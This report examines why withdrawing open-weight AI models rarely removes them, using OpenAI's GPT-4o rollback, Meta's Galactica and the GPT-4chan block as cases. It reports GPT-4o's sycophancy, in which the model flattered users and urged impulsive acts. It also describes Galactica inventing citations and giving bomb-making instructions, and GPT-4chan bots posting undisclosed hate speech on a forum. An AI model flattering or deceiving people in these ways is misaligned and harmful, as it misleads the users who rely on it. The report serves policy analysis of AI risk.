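# Why withdrawal fails for open-weight and downloadable AI models

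## What does it mean to withdraw an AI model?

Withdrawing an AI model means that its provider, usually the company or research group that built it, stops offering it. The provider may shut down a service, close a public demonstration or delete downloadable files. If the only copies are on the provider's own servers, every user loses access at once. But if the provider has published the model, other people already have copies, which keep working.

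### Weights, hosted models and downloads

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using a very large set of examples, and they then determine what output the model gives for each input. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 report on open models that performance also depends on other things, such as the training data and the model's architecture (the way its calculations fit together). For withdrawal, though, the file matters most, because anyone who has it and a sufficiently powerful computer can run the model.

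A hosted model stays on servers that its provider controls. People use it through a web page or an API (a connection for programs) and receive only its answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from over 30 countries and international organisations, sets out a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat apps and APIs, to releases that include the weights, training code and data. Anthropic's Claude 4 is hosted, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. People often call models like Llama "open source", but the term is loose because their makers usually keep the training code and data to themselves.

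Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, divides the same scale at the point where the weights become downloadable. A developer can tighten a filter, revoke an account or shut the system down only before that point.

Open-weight models mostly reach the public through sharing platforms, the best known of which is the Hub, run by the company Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular there, found 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. A repository is a folder of files with a record of every change. According to Hugging Face, the Hub also hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", small web apps that mostly let visitors try a model in the browser. Such a demo is separate from the model's files, and either can disappear while the other stays up.

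Many of the repositories hold derivatives, which are models made from another model's weights. The maker may have trained the original further on new data (fine-tuning), merged it with other models, or stored its numbers at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine (quantisation). Derivatives are common because making one takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. A derivative is a new file, often under a different name and in someone else's account, so deleting the original does not remove it. There are also mirrors, which offer the same files unchanged from another account, site or file-sharing network. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI itself released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a network in which users pass pieces of a file to one another and no single party is in charge.

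### The self-correction argument

One reassuring argument about AI risk relies heavily on withdrawal. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful version of it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they write, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". They argue that organisations hand over consequential decisions only to systems that have behaved well in smaller matters, and that those that skip this step lose out in the market. In their example of self-driving cars, Cruise deployed aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

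The general argument, which this report calls the self-correction argument, needs four things to be true:

1. The system's misbehaviour becomes visible.
2. The provider responds by withdrawing the system.
3. The withdrawal ends people's exposure to it.
4. The provider learns from the failure and builds the next version differently.

The argument bears on whether anyone would knowingly leave a dangerous AI in use. If all four premises hold, people will soon switch off any system they know to be dangerous, and the remaining worry is about dangers nobody has noticed. If the third premise fails, a model can keep running even after it has become notorious and its own maker has disowned it.

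Narayanan and Kapoor concede that correction doesn't happen everywhere. They say market forces did little about social media feeds, where it is hard to attribute a harm to a product, and they want regulation to fill such gaps. They rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters and screening of DNA orders, to counter deliberate misuse. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore doesn't depend on the third premise, unlike the simpler claim that bad AI goes away because companies pull it.

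For a hosted model the simpler claim can be quite accurate. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days. Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, to reduce the worst of this behaviour. On Monday they began a rollback, returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over similar behaviour problems.

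All four premises held within about a week, although the first was initially weak. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the trial users liked it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with OpenAI's August 2025 release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have apologised, deleted the files from its page and published a better version, but it could not have moved anyone back to an earlier one.

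### Four powers behind a rollback

OpenAI could do what it did that weekend because it controlled every copy of the model, could see how people were using it, could update it, and could cut off access. These are easy to mistake for a single ability, since the provider of a hosted model has them all.

Control of the copies comes first, because the rest mostly depend on it. The provider of a hosted model knows where the file is and how many copies exist, unless someone has stolen one or a business partner has carelessly leaked one. Each download of an open-weight model creates a copy that its new owner can duplicate without telling anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The paper's co-authors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese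 developer that publishes open weights itself, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate this.

A host can see how its model is used, because it can log requests, look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account. A downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware and sends nothing back to the developer. NTIA observes that hospitals and banks like open weights because they don't have to share their data with the developer. But this also means the developer learns of misuse only indirectly, for instance by examining public derivatives or studying how people abuse similar hosted models. This weakens the first premise of the self-correction argument as well as the third, though not in every respect, because outside researchers can examine published weights far more closely than a hosted system and may find faults that the developer missed.

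Updates also work differently for open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues note that hosts can roll out fixes to all users, while open-weight developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt theirs. A host replaces the model behind the same web address, so even people who never heard there was a problem get the new one. The maker of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version. Some users won't hear about it, others have built derivatives on the old weights and would have to repeat their work on the new ones, and anyone who liked the fault has good reason to keep the old version. The maker may well learn from the episode, as the fourth premise requires, and apply the lesson to the next release, but the old one remains in circulation.

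Withdrawing a model can also mean cutting off access to it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes measures that providers of hosted models can take after release. A provider can block particular users, limit how many outputs the model produces per hour, filter answers, disable features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down altogether, and it can combine these measures to suit the incident. Shutdown is the most drastic, and a company whose customers depend on the model will often prefer something milder. People who run a downloaded copy don't need an account that the provider could suspend, and the paper excludes open models from its scheme at the outset because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them.

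Very large models are a partial exception. They need more computing power than most people own, so users tend to run them in commercial data centres, and NTIA notes that model size therefore affects how much legal means such as takedown requests can achieve. A court or regulator can reach a data centre's operator, but early image generators and many language models are small enough to run on a laptop, where there is no such operator.

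Users can still trick hosted models into giving harmful answers, and some customers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that providers sell. But Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the provider can detect these attacks and revoke access. The provider can do neither when someone attacks a downloaded copy.

### Closing a demo, removing a page, recalling copies

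News that a company has "pulled" a model can refer to any of three acts, and they have very different effects.

| Act | What happens | What it stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a demo | The provider switches off the web page or app where visitors try the model | Casual use through a browser | Downloads, if the files are still up, and all use of existing copies |
| Removing a download page (a takedown) | The maker or the platform deletes or blocks the files | New downloads from that address | Existing copies, mirrors and derivatives |
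| Recalling copies | Somebody retrieves or disables the copies that others hold | Use of the model itself | Nothing, if the recall is complete |

Meta began withdrawing Galactica, its language model for science, by taking down a demo. Hugging Face blocked access to the files of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. For a hosted model, there is little need to distinguish between the acts of withdrawal, because closing the service accomplishes all three. Once the weights have been released, each act has to happen separately, and only the third would satisfy the third premise.

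Nobody can at present withdraw every copy of a model whose weights have been released. Bengio and colleagues write that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". They still consider takedowns a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, because some people can no longer find a copy once a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face removes the model. Motivated people can still get it if anyone has stored it or posted it elsewhere. A takedown can therefore reduce use without ending it, and the size of the reduction will differ from model to model.

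### What a download count records

The Hub displays a download count for each model, but a counted download may not include any of the model's weights. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a model may consist of dozens of files, so the platform counts only requests for certain "query files". The default is config.json, a small text file that describes the model's set-up. Every request for a query file adds one to the count, including HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching its contents.

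The rule for counting downloads varies by file type. For GGUF, a format popular for running models on home computers, every file counts, so one person who downloads a whole repository adds several downloads to the total. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that the figures "are not deduplicated by user". The company sells publishers the detailed logs they would need to count unique downloaders.

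Friedman reports in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the most-downloaded model on the Hub in July 2026 was a small tool for comparing sentences, with 255.4 million downloads. The public figure covers only the previous 30 days, and most of the traffic is presumably software requesting the same files repeatedly, so the count does not show how many people downloaded the model. The same caution applies to the more than 3 million monthly downloads that Casper and colleagues report for gpt-oss-120b.

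Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once, keep it on its own servers and serve millions of customers from it, but the Hub counts only one download. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, lists this among the limits of its data, along with traffic through other platforms such as ModelScope. The report still finds that the Hub's figures correlate strongly with the other usage data available, so they are reasonable evidence of which models are popular and how trends are moving. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) instead used Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicates removed, because the public numbers were less exact.

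The Hub's download counts are least useful after a model is withdrawn. The Hub counts requests as it serves the files, so a takedown that stops the serving also stops the counting. The Hub doesn't count copies shared over BitTorrent or between hard disks. A model whose count has dropped to zero may therefore have no users left or as many as it had the week before.

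## What did Meta remove when it took down Galactica?

Meta removed only the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science that it launched on 15 November 2022. It took the demo down within days, after scientists showed how often the model was wrong. Meta had published the weights at the same time as the demo, and they were still on its own download page in July 2026.

### A model trained on papers

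Papers with Code, a team inside Meta's AI division, built Galactica to help researchers who could no longer keep up with their own fields. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) called language models "a new interface for science". They argued that search engines only point to documents, while a language model could absorb the literature and write reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request.

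Meta trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). About 83% came from 48 million scientific papers, and the rest included code, encyclopedias, chemical formulas and protein sequences. Meta released the model in five sizes, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 30 billion and 120 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

Galactica's results on some tests were very good for 2022. It scored 68.2% at reproducing technical equations, against 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The largest version of Galactica scored 20.4% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while Google's PaLM, more than four times as big, scored 8.8%. But Galactica scored only 26% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are true.

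The team had also trained Galactica to suggest citations, which it generated like any other text, by predicting what was likely to come next. It didn't look anything up, so a reference could have a believable title and a real author and still not exist. Taylor and colleagues knew about this sort of problem and wrote that a layer for checking a model's output was "critical for production applications", but they left it for future work.

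### Two days or three

Users found faults within hours. Vice reported that the demo attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers and linked to nonexistent code repositories. The trade site Voicebot, in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, described outputs stating that land squids exist and that 29 is the highest prime number. The demo also filtered content poorly. According to Vice, the computer scientist Willie Agnew got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Voicebot noted that the demo would not write about naked mole rats but gave instructions for making a fertiliser bomb.

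The change log on the Hugging Face Hub page for the largest Galactica model, Meta's *galactica-120b* (2022), gives some dates missing from the press coverage.

| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 15 November | Meta launches Galactica with a public demo, and users begin posting its mistakes |
| Wednesday 16 November | The log for the 120-billion-parameter model's page begins |
| Thursday 17 November | Meta takes down the demo early in the morning; Papers with Code announces that it has "paused" the demo and that the models remain available to researchers |
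| Friday 18 November | A Hugging Face employee disables the test widget on the largest model's page |
| Tuesday 6 December | Marcin Kardas, one of Galactica's makers, adds a logo to the same page |

Sources disagree about how long the demo lasted because they count differently. From the 15th to the 17th is two days, the figure the AI researcher Andrew Ng used. Most headlines said three days because the demo was online on three calendar dates.

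The widget was a box on the model's page where visitors could type a prompt and see the result in their browser. It was separate from Meta's demo, so people may have been able to try Galactica casually for a day after the demo closed. The log contains no reason for the change. The files stayed up, and Kardas added a logo almost three weeks later, which suggests that the team was still maintaining the page.

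### What stayed available

Anyone could still download all five sizes of Galactica. On the model page, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, Meta warns that the model often produces plausible but false statements and advises against using it in products without safeguards. The licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, lets people copy and share the model for non-commercial purposes. A copy of the page from 28 July 2026 shows 701 downloads of the largest model in the previous month, though download counts on the Hub are only a rough guide to the number of users.

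Papers with Code had also written a software package, *API for the GALACTICA model*, which lets a programmer load any of the five model sizes with a line or two of code. It was still available in July 2026. At 27.9 kilobytes, the package is far too small to contain the weights, so it has to download them from elsewhere and is useful to new users only while someone hosts them.

Other catalogues also list the model, including Microsoft Azure's, which offers the smallest size as *facebook-galactica-125m* under the same licence. Azure's entry dates from May 2023, six months after the demo closed, which suggests that the bad publicity did not deter distributors.

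Some scientists also kept building on Galactica, doing roughly what Meta had hoped they would. In 2024 the OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University released LlaSMol, a family of chemistry models that includes *LlaSMol-Galactica-6.7B*. The group made this model by training Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter Galactica further on chemistry tasks using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers called an adapter. The group published only the adapter, which doesn't work without Galactica's original weights. If Meta had deleted those weights, new users of the model would have had to find a mirror. An adapter is therefore more vulnerable to a takedown than a derivative that contains a full set of weights.

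Some well-informed people didn't realise how much was left. Voicebot reported that the models were available only to researchers who asked for them, though the model page had no such requirement. The statistician Andrew Gelman quoted the Papers with Code statement in full in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022) and wondered what a pause could mean if the models remain available. Soon afterwards, he guessed in the comments that nobody new could try Galactica. Aaron Snoswell and Jean Burgess got closer in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (2022), noting in a parenthesis that anyone could still use the model's code.

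### Dangerous, or a kitchen knife?

Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, made the best-known case against Galactica. He asked it about subjects he knew and said its answers were wrong or biased every time but sounded authoritative. In a post that Silicon Republic reproduced, he predicted that such text would get into real scientific submissions and be hard to detect.

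Snoswell and Burgess had a similar experience when they asked Galactica about their own fields. It used the right vocabulary but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They pointed out that an explanation only an expert can check is of little use to anyone who needs one. They also worried that dishonest authors could mass-produce fake papers and overwhelm peer reviewers already short of time.

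Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought most of this was absurd. He replied to Gelman that Galactica was a research project, not a product, and that people should see it as a very good predictive keyboard for scientists. Critics had asked it for articles on the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass, then announced that it would destroy society. He compared this to banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them, and added that most of the critics had never tried Galactica.

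His comparison is fair for someone who deliberately asks for nonsense, but Black's complaint was about honest questions. LeCun had also helped create the expectations he was now complaining about by tweeting on launch day that Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Gelman also argued that if Meta wanted the public to find weaknesses, typing in strange prompts was a reasonable way to do it.

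Ng took a position between them. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, he praised the research and asked people to be kinder to the researchers, but said he would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo's release, perhaps with limited-access trials. He also congratulated the team on withdrawing the model so quickly, and described earlier racist algorithms and toxic chatbots as chances to learn and improve. This is close to the self-correction argument. But Ng was praising the closure of a demo, and a determined person could still use the downloaded weights for large-scale fakery, the possibility that worried him most.

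Accounts differ on why Meta closed the demo. LeCun said that the team was so distraught by the reaction that it decided to do so without pressure from management or the press office. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the aim was "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". Both may be true, but if the distress mattered more, that would help explain why Meta left the weights up, because the embarrassing screenshots came from the demo and hardly anybody was complaining about the download page.

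### What closing the demo did achieve

Closing the demo probably stopped most of the use Galactica was getting that week. Anyone with a browser could use the demo, but very few people owned the equipment to run the largest model. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, its 120 billion parameters take up about 240 gigabytes of memory. The model page also gives instructions for loading it at one byte per parameter, which halves that to 120 gigabytes, but a top-of-the-range home graphics card in 2022 had only 24. Most journalists, students and curious scientists therefore lost access to the largest model when the demo closed.

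A good gaming computer could run the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which needs around 13 gigabytes of memory, and an ordinary laptop could run the 1.3-billion-parameter model. These smaller models were less accurate than the largest one. That is a serious drawback for a chemist but a minor one for somebody producing fake papers, where plausible wording matters more than correct content.

Closing the website dealt well with the harm Pineau described, people trusting Galactica by mistake, because most of those people had reached the model through the site. It did much less to prevent deliberate fraud, since anyone planning to mass-produce papers has a reason to install software and perhaps rent a more powerful computer.

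Hardware limits also weaken with time. When Meta closed the demo, almost no one had a machine that could run the full 120-billion-parameter Galactica. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a desktop computer, Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor can use, which is enough to hold two copies of the model.

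The 701 downloads are a poor measure of how well the withdrawal worked, because interest in Galactica would presumably have collapsed even if the demo had stayed online. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after the demo closed, and by VentureBeat's account it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. ChatGPT had the same tendency to make things up, and it gave anyone who wanted fluent scientific prose, true or false, an easier way to get it.

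When Meta closed the demo, it also lost its only way to observe how people used Galactica. Ross Taylor, the model's lead author, later wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2023) that one purpose of the demo was to learn what scientific questions people would ask a language model, so that the team could train later versions on them.

### From a request form to Muse Spark

Meta's next big language model was Llama, which it released on 24 February 2023. This time, researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. Asked why, LeCun said that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". About a week after the release, according to VentureBeat, somebody posted a download link for the weights on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum.

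The form let Meta control who received a copy from it, but not what they did with the copy afterwards. It kept the model from spreading for about a week, until a single leak defeated it. A form like this may still slow down casual users, and it gives the company a list of names.

Meta kept releasing model weights, including Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023 and a version for programmers in August. This practice became central to its identity in AI and set it apart from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which generally kept their best models on their own servers.

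Meta's policy became less clear in the year to August 2026 as the company mixed open and closed releases, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new series. Fortune (2026) reported that, unlike Meta's earlier models, Muse Spark was mainly for use inside the company's own products. On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller relative that can run on a laptop, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) said the Muse Spark 1.2 weights would come within a few weeks.

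The weights came out on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. By then the model was no longer Meta's best. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it planned to open that model. On 12 October, Meta introduced the still more capable models described in its *Muse Wonder* (2026) and offered them through its API. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

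As of late 2026, Meta keeps its best models on servers it controls and publishes the weights of some slightly less capable ones. Muse Spark Open is still very large, with 816 billion parameters. Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the model met the company's thresholds in Meta's pre-release tests for the most severe dangers.

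### Did Meta learn from Galactica?

People at Meta have been fairly open about what they learned from Galactica. Taylor admitted that his team of eight was overstretched and had released a demo of a base model, trained only to continue text, without checks. The team had relied on four disclaimers about hallucination, and he conceded that they should have known better. Pineau regretted that there had been no guide to responsible use, and said that Meta had misjudged what the public would expect and had applied the lessons to its next models. In his answer about the form, LeCun tied Llama's gating directly to Galactica, although the lesson he seems to have drawn is that critics are unpleasant.

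Meta released Galactica's demo and weights together, so when the public found the model's faults within hours, the files were already available. If Meta had run the demo alone for even a month, it could have decided what to do about the weights while it still held every copy.

Muse Spark 1.2 went through something like that. Meta had it on the market by 10 August and published the weights over two months later, after more training and testing. This looks like the right procedure, but it isn't clear that Galactica influenced it. Selling access to the newest model while giving away an older one also makes commercial sense, and Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum against its rivals. Meta's stated philosophy doesn't treat wide distribution as a hazard to minimize, either. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls balance of power "the foundation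 of safety" and regards the concentration of AI in a few hands as the greater danger.

Someone who shares that view might say Meta was right to leave Galactica's weights up, and LlaSMol is some evidence for this. The drawback is that all the checking has to happen before release. Meta offered the weights of Muse Spark Open through Amazon, Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft on the day it released the model, and it has no more power over the downloaded copies than it had over Galactica's in November 2022.

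## What did Hugging Face's block on GPT-4chan achieve?

In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that imitates posts from an abusive internet forum. The block removed the easiest way to get the model, but it came about four days after the release. By then the Hub had recorded over 1,400 downloads, and people were already offering copies elsewhere. Hugging Face, which had not made GPT-4chan, left the model's page up. When Meta withdrew its own model, Galactica, five months later, it closed the demo but left the files available.

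### An open model and an open archive

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built GPT-4chan from materials that anyone could download. He started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model from the open-source group EleutherAI. He then trained it further on posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where anonymous users share racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages.

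Antonis Papasavva and colleagues had collected the posts for research and described them in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). Their archive contains 134.5 million posts in 3.3 million threads, from June 2016 to November 2019. 4chan permanently deletes old posts, so researchers would otherwise have no access to most of them. The team hoped the archive would help people study 4chan's influence on the rest of the web.

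Kilcher would have struggled to do the same with GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that GPT-3 had guardrails against this kind of use, and she argued on Twitter that OpenAI would have banned him for trying. EleutherAI had published GPT-J's weights, so Kilcher could use the model without an account that EleutherAI could close.

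### Thirty thousand posts

Kilcher used the model to run bots on /pol/ without telling anyone there. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that ten bots made about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, roughly a tenth of all posts on the board.

Users noticed that somebody was posting at an implausible rate, and some suspected a government agent or a whole team. People on /pol/ often post a picture with no text. The model had learned to leave out the text but couldn't add a picture, so it posted blank messages, which eventually exposed the bots. After Kilcher stopped the bots, users kept accusing one another of being bots.

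He revealed all this in a video on 3 June, in which he called GPT-4chan "the most horrible model on the internet". He also put the weights on the Hub, opened a website where anyone could try the model, and published code for running it on a server, but not the code for the bots. In his documentation, he warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech and strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits.

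### From a warning to an indefinite block

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face's staff a few weeks before the release, but the company's gating feature wasn't ready and nobody asked him to wait. The company also had no content policy that covered the case. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, found that the company's 2021 terms of service contained little about moderation beyond the right to remove anything at its sole discretion. Staff could therefore do as they liked, but had to work out the principles as they went along.

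| Step in June 2022 | What Hugging Face did | What a visitor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, by 6 June | Insisted on clear warnings and disabled the test widget on the model's page | Download the weights freely |
| Gating, 7 June | Made people accept terms before they could reach the files | Download the weights after accepting |
| Stop to downloads, apparently also 7 June | Blocked the files for everyone | Read the page and its discussions |
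| Indefinite block, later that month | Announced that the files would stay blocked | Read the page and its discussions |

Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, explained the conditions in *Decision to Post*, a discussion Cramer had opened under the username KCramer. He called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But he thought the model could show researchers what 4chan text does to a language model, and perhaps help them clean up other models' training data, where such text sometimes ends up anyway.

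Disabling the widget was a weak measure. One commenter pointed out that the widget gave a visitor one reply at a time, while someone with the weights could generate and post thousands automatically, as Kilcher had just done. Delangue had also said a gating feature was coming, and several people asked why the files should stay open until then. His engineers in Paris rushed out a first version on the morning of 7 June. Delangue then told Vice that the company had gone further and blocked all downloads.

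In the thread *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, asked what he could do to get the model back. He would accept warnings or registration, but did not want a ban on all experiments with people or a definition of misuse that depended on other websites' terms of service. A commenter suggested a stricter gate that would require applicants to state what research they planned.

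A staff member replied that the team had weighed open and reproducible research, the spread of content that directly hurts people, and cooperation with the developer. The team had first tried to get Kilcher to update the page, but thought the matter too sensitive to leave for long. When time ran out, they decided that the concern about harm outweighed the case for openness.

Lewis Tunstall, also of Hugging Face, later announced the indefinite block in ykilcher's thread. He wrote that the staff could see why researchers wanted to examine the model but "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would ensure people used it only for research. He added that they should have asked Kilcher to delay the release until they understood the trade-offs better.

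No gate could meet that standard, because a gate controls only who gets the file, not what they do with it. Many gates also check very little. *Economies of Open Intelligence* notes that users often get access to a gated model just by agreeing to share their username and email address with its author. Gorwa and Veale point out that platforms don't verify these details, and suggest that the procedure may be closer to "friction theatre" than meaningful prevention of abuse.

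Applied consistently, Tunstall's reason would rule out most gated models, because almost all of them have some harmful use. It is more persuasive for GPT-4chan than for most, because GPT-4chan produced abuse in response to ordinary prompts. Cramer tried it four times with harmless tweets and got three offensive replies, including a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

### Over 1,400 downloads and a torrent

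The block came too late to stop people from getting copies of the model. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, reported over 1,400 downloads before the removal, and the researcher Arthur Holland Michel put the figure at 1,500 on 7 June. The Hub's figures count requests, so fewer people than that probably downloaded the model, but even one person sharing a copy can be enough to keep a model available.

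The first person on record as having run into the block was a self-described researcher, who did so almost immediately. In KCramer's thread, this user wrote that they wanted to experiment with GPT-4chan for research, but the download failed even after they had clicked through the gate. Another user promptly offered a way round the block, replying that he had already copied everything to other sites.

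While staff were still deliberating, someone also posted links in Kilcher's thread to two versions of the model on a file-sharing network. One was for ordinary processors and the other, stored at lower precision, was for graphics cards. The post included checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. If a downloaded file produces the same code as the original, the two are almost certainly identical. A model downloaded from a stranger may have been altered or contain hidden malicious software, and a checksum from a trusted source largely removes that risk. According to The Gradient, people also shared links to copies on Twitter, Reddit, Hacker News and Kilcher's own chat server.

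Kilcher next asked whether he could link to another download source from the model's page. Tunstall thought he shouldn't, because that would defeat the purpose of limiting access, and Delangue agreed. Kilcher then asked about two borderline items already on the page, a link to a project website and checksums for people who got the model by torrent. Staff let him keep the link, even if the website explained how to obtain the model, but required him to remove the checksums.

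Hugging Face's block made copies of GPT-4chan a little harder to find and verify from the model's best-known page. The company could do little more, because it did not control Kilcher's website or the file-sharing networks.

The block may even have prompted some copying. Later in ykilcher's thread, someone writing for a company called Cynthia Systems announced that it would make extra backups of models that others might consider inappropriate or controversial. Whether it did is unclear, but several days of public debate about removing a file give people a reason and the time to save it.

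The block still prevented many downloads. The model had been downloaded over 1,400 times in about four days, a rate that would have brought more than 10,000 downloads in a month, although interest would surely have faded once the news moved on. Hugging Face also broke the usual way of loading the model, a single line of code that fetches the files from the Hub. Kilcher's video had about 143,000 views within days, and many curious viewers presumably gave up when the download failed. The block was least effective against people who could program a bot, its supporters' main worry, because they could probably also use a torrent.

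### A harm unique to this model

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, alerted Hugging Face to the model on the day of the video. She had no objection to training a model on 4chan posts and testing it, but she opposed giving it to everyone, especially after its author had used it on a forum with many teenage readers who hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

She based her remedy on how medicine controls access to sensitive data. Researchers who want such data often have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement. For MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, they must also pass a course in research ethics. In Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, she called Hugging Face a "model custodian" that should assess the harm its hosted models might cause and put the harmful ones behind an approval process. Other critics wanted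 the weights removed immediately, before anyone could use them to automate harassment.

Kilcher challenged her to name a concrete harm that someone could cause with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple database of swear words. He told Vice that his bots were mild by the standards of /pol/ and that nobody there had been "even a bit hurt". He also said the model was too erratic for targeted campaigns.

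It is reasonable to ask what the release added to what was already available, though Kilcher's critics tended to dismiss the question. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, stresses that both the base model and the posts were free to download, and that training a model is not very hard. Hugging Face's block changed neither fact. But if Kilcher was right that the release added almost nothing, the block can't have deprived the public of much.

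Andrey Kurenkov, then a PhD student at Stanford, gave the most detailed reply in The Gradient. Kilcher had explained how to make the model, released a finished version and linked to code for running it on a server. Kurenkov considered these the first several steps towards a hate-speech bot, and thought they would be a real help to someone who could program but knew little about AI. He compared the demand for proof of harm to releasing a malware toolkit and arguing a few days later that it must be fine because no damage had been found.

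Kurenkov was surely right that a few days was too soon to judge. The size of the block's effect is harder to determine. Mellor, Vice and The Gradient reported no case of a downloader running such bots in the days after the release, but this is weak evidence that none did, because bots are hard to identify on an anonymous forum. Users of /pol/ needed several days to recognise Kilcher's bots, even though these made roughly one in ten posts.

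On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. Liang accepted that there were good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but thought this deployment had none. Vee observes that the signatories mostly belonged to universities and technology companies, while Kilcher had worked alone and answered to no ethics board. Hugging Face was one of the few organisations that could do more than criticise him.

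### Was GPT-4chan more truthful?

Kilcher's best argument for keeping the model available was its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions. GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3, and Kilcher joked in his video that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably" makes a model more truthful.

In The Gradient, Kurenkov gave a more mundane explanation for GPT-4chan's higher score. On the multiple-choice part of the test, GPT-J and GPT-3 do worse than random guessing because they have absorbed the misconceptions that the questions target. GPT-4chan also did worse than random guessing, but by a slightly smaller margin. Kurenkov thought the extra training had probably made it forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, and that training GPT-J on random strings would have raised the score even further. Where models had to write their own answers, the test counted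 true but irrelevant replies as truthful, which may have favoured a model that rambled.

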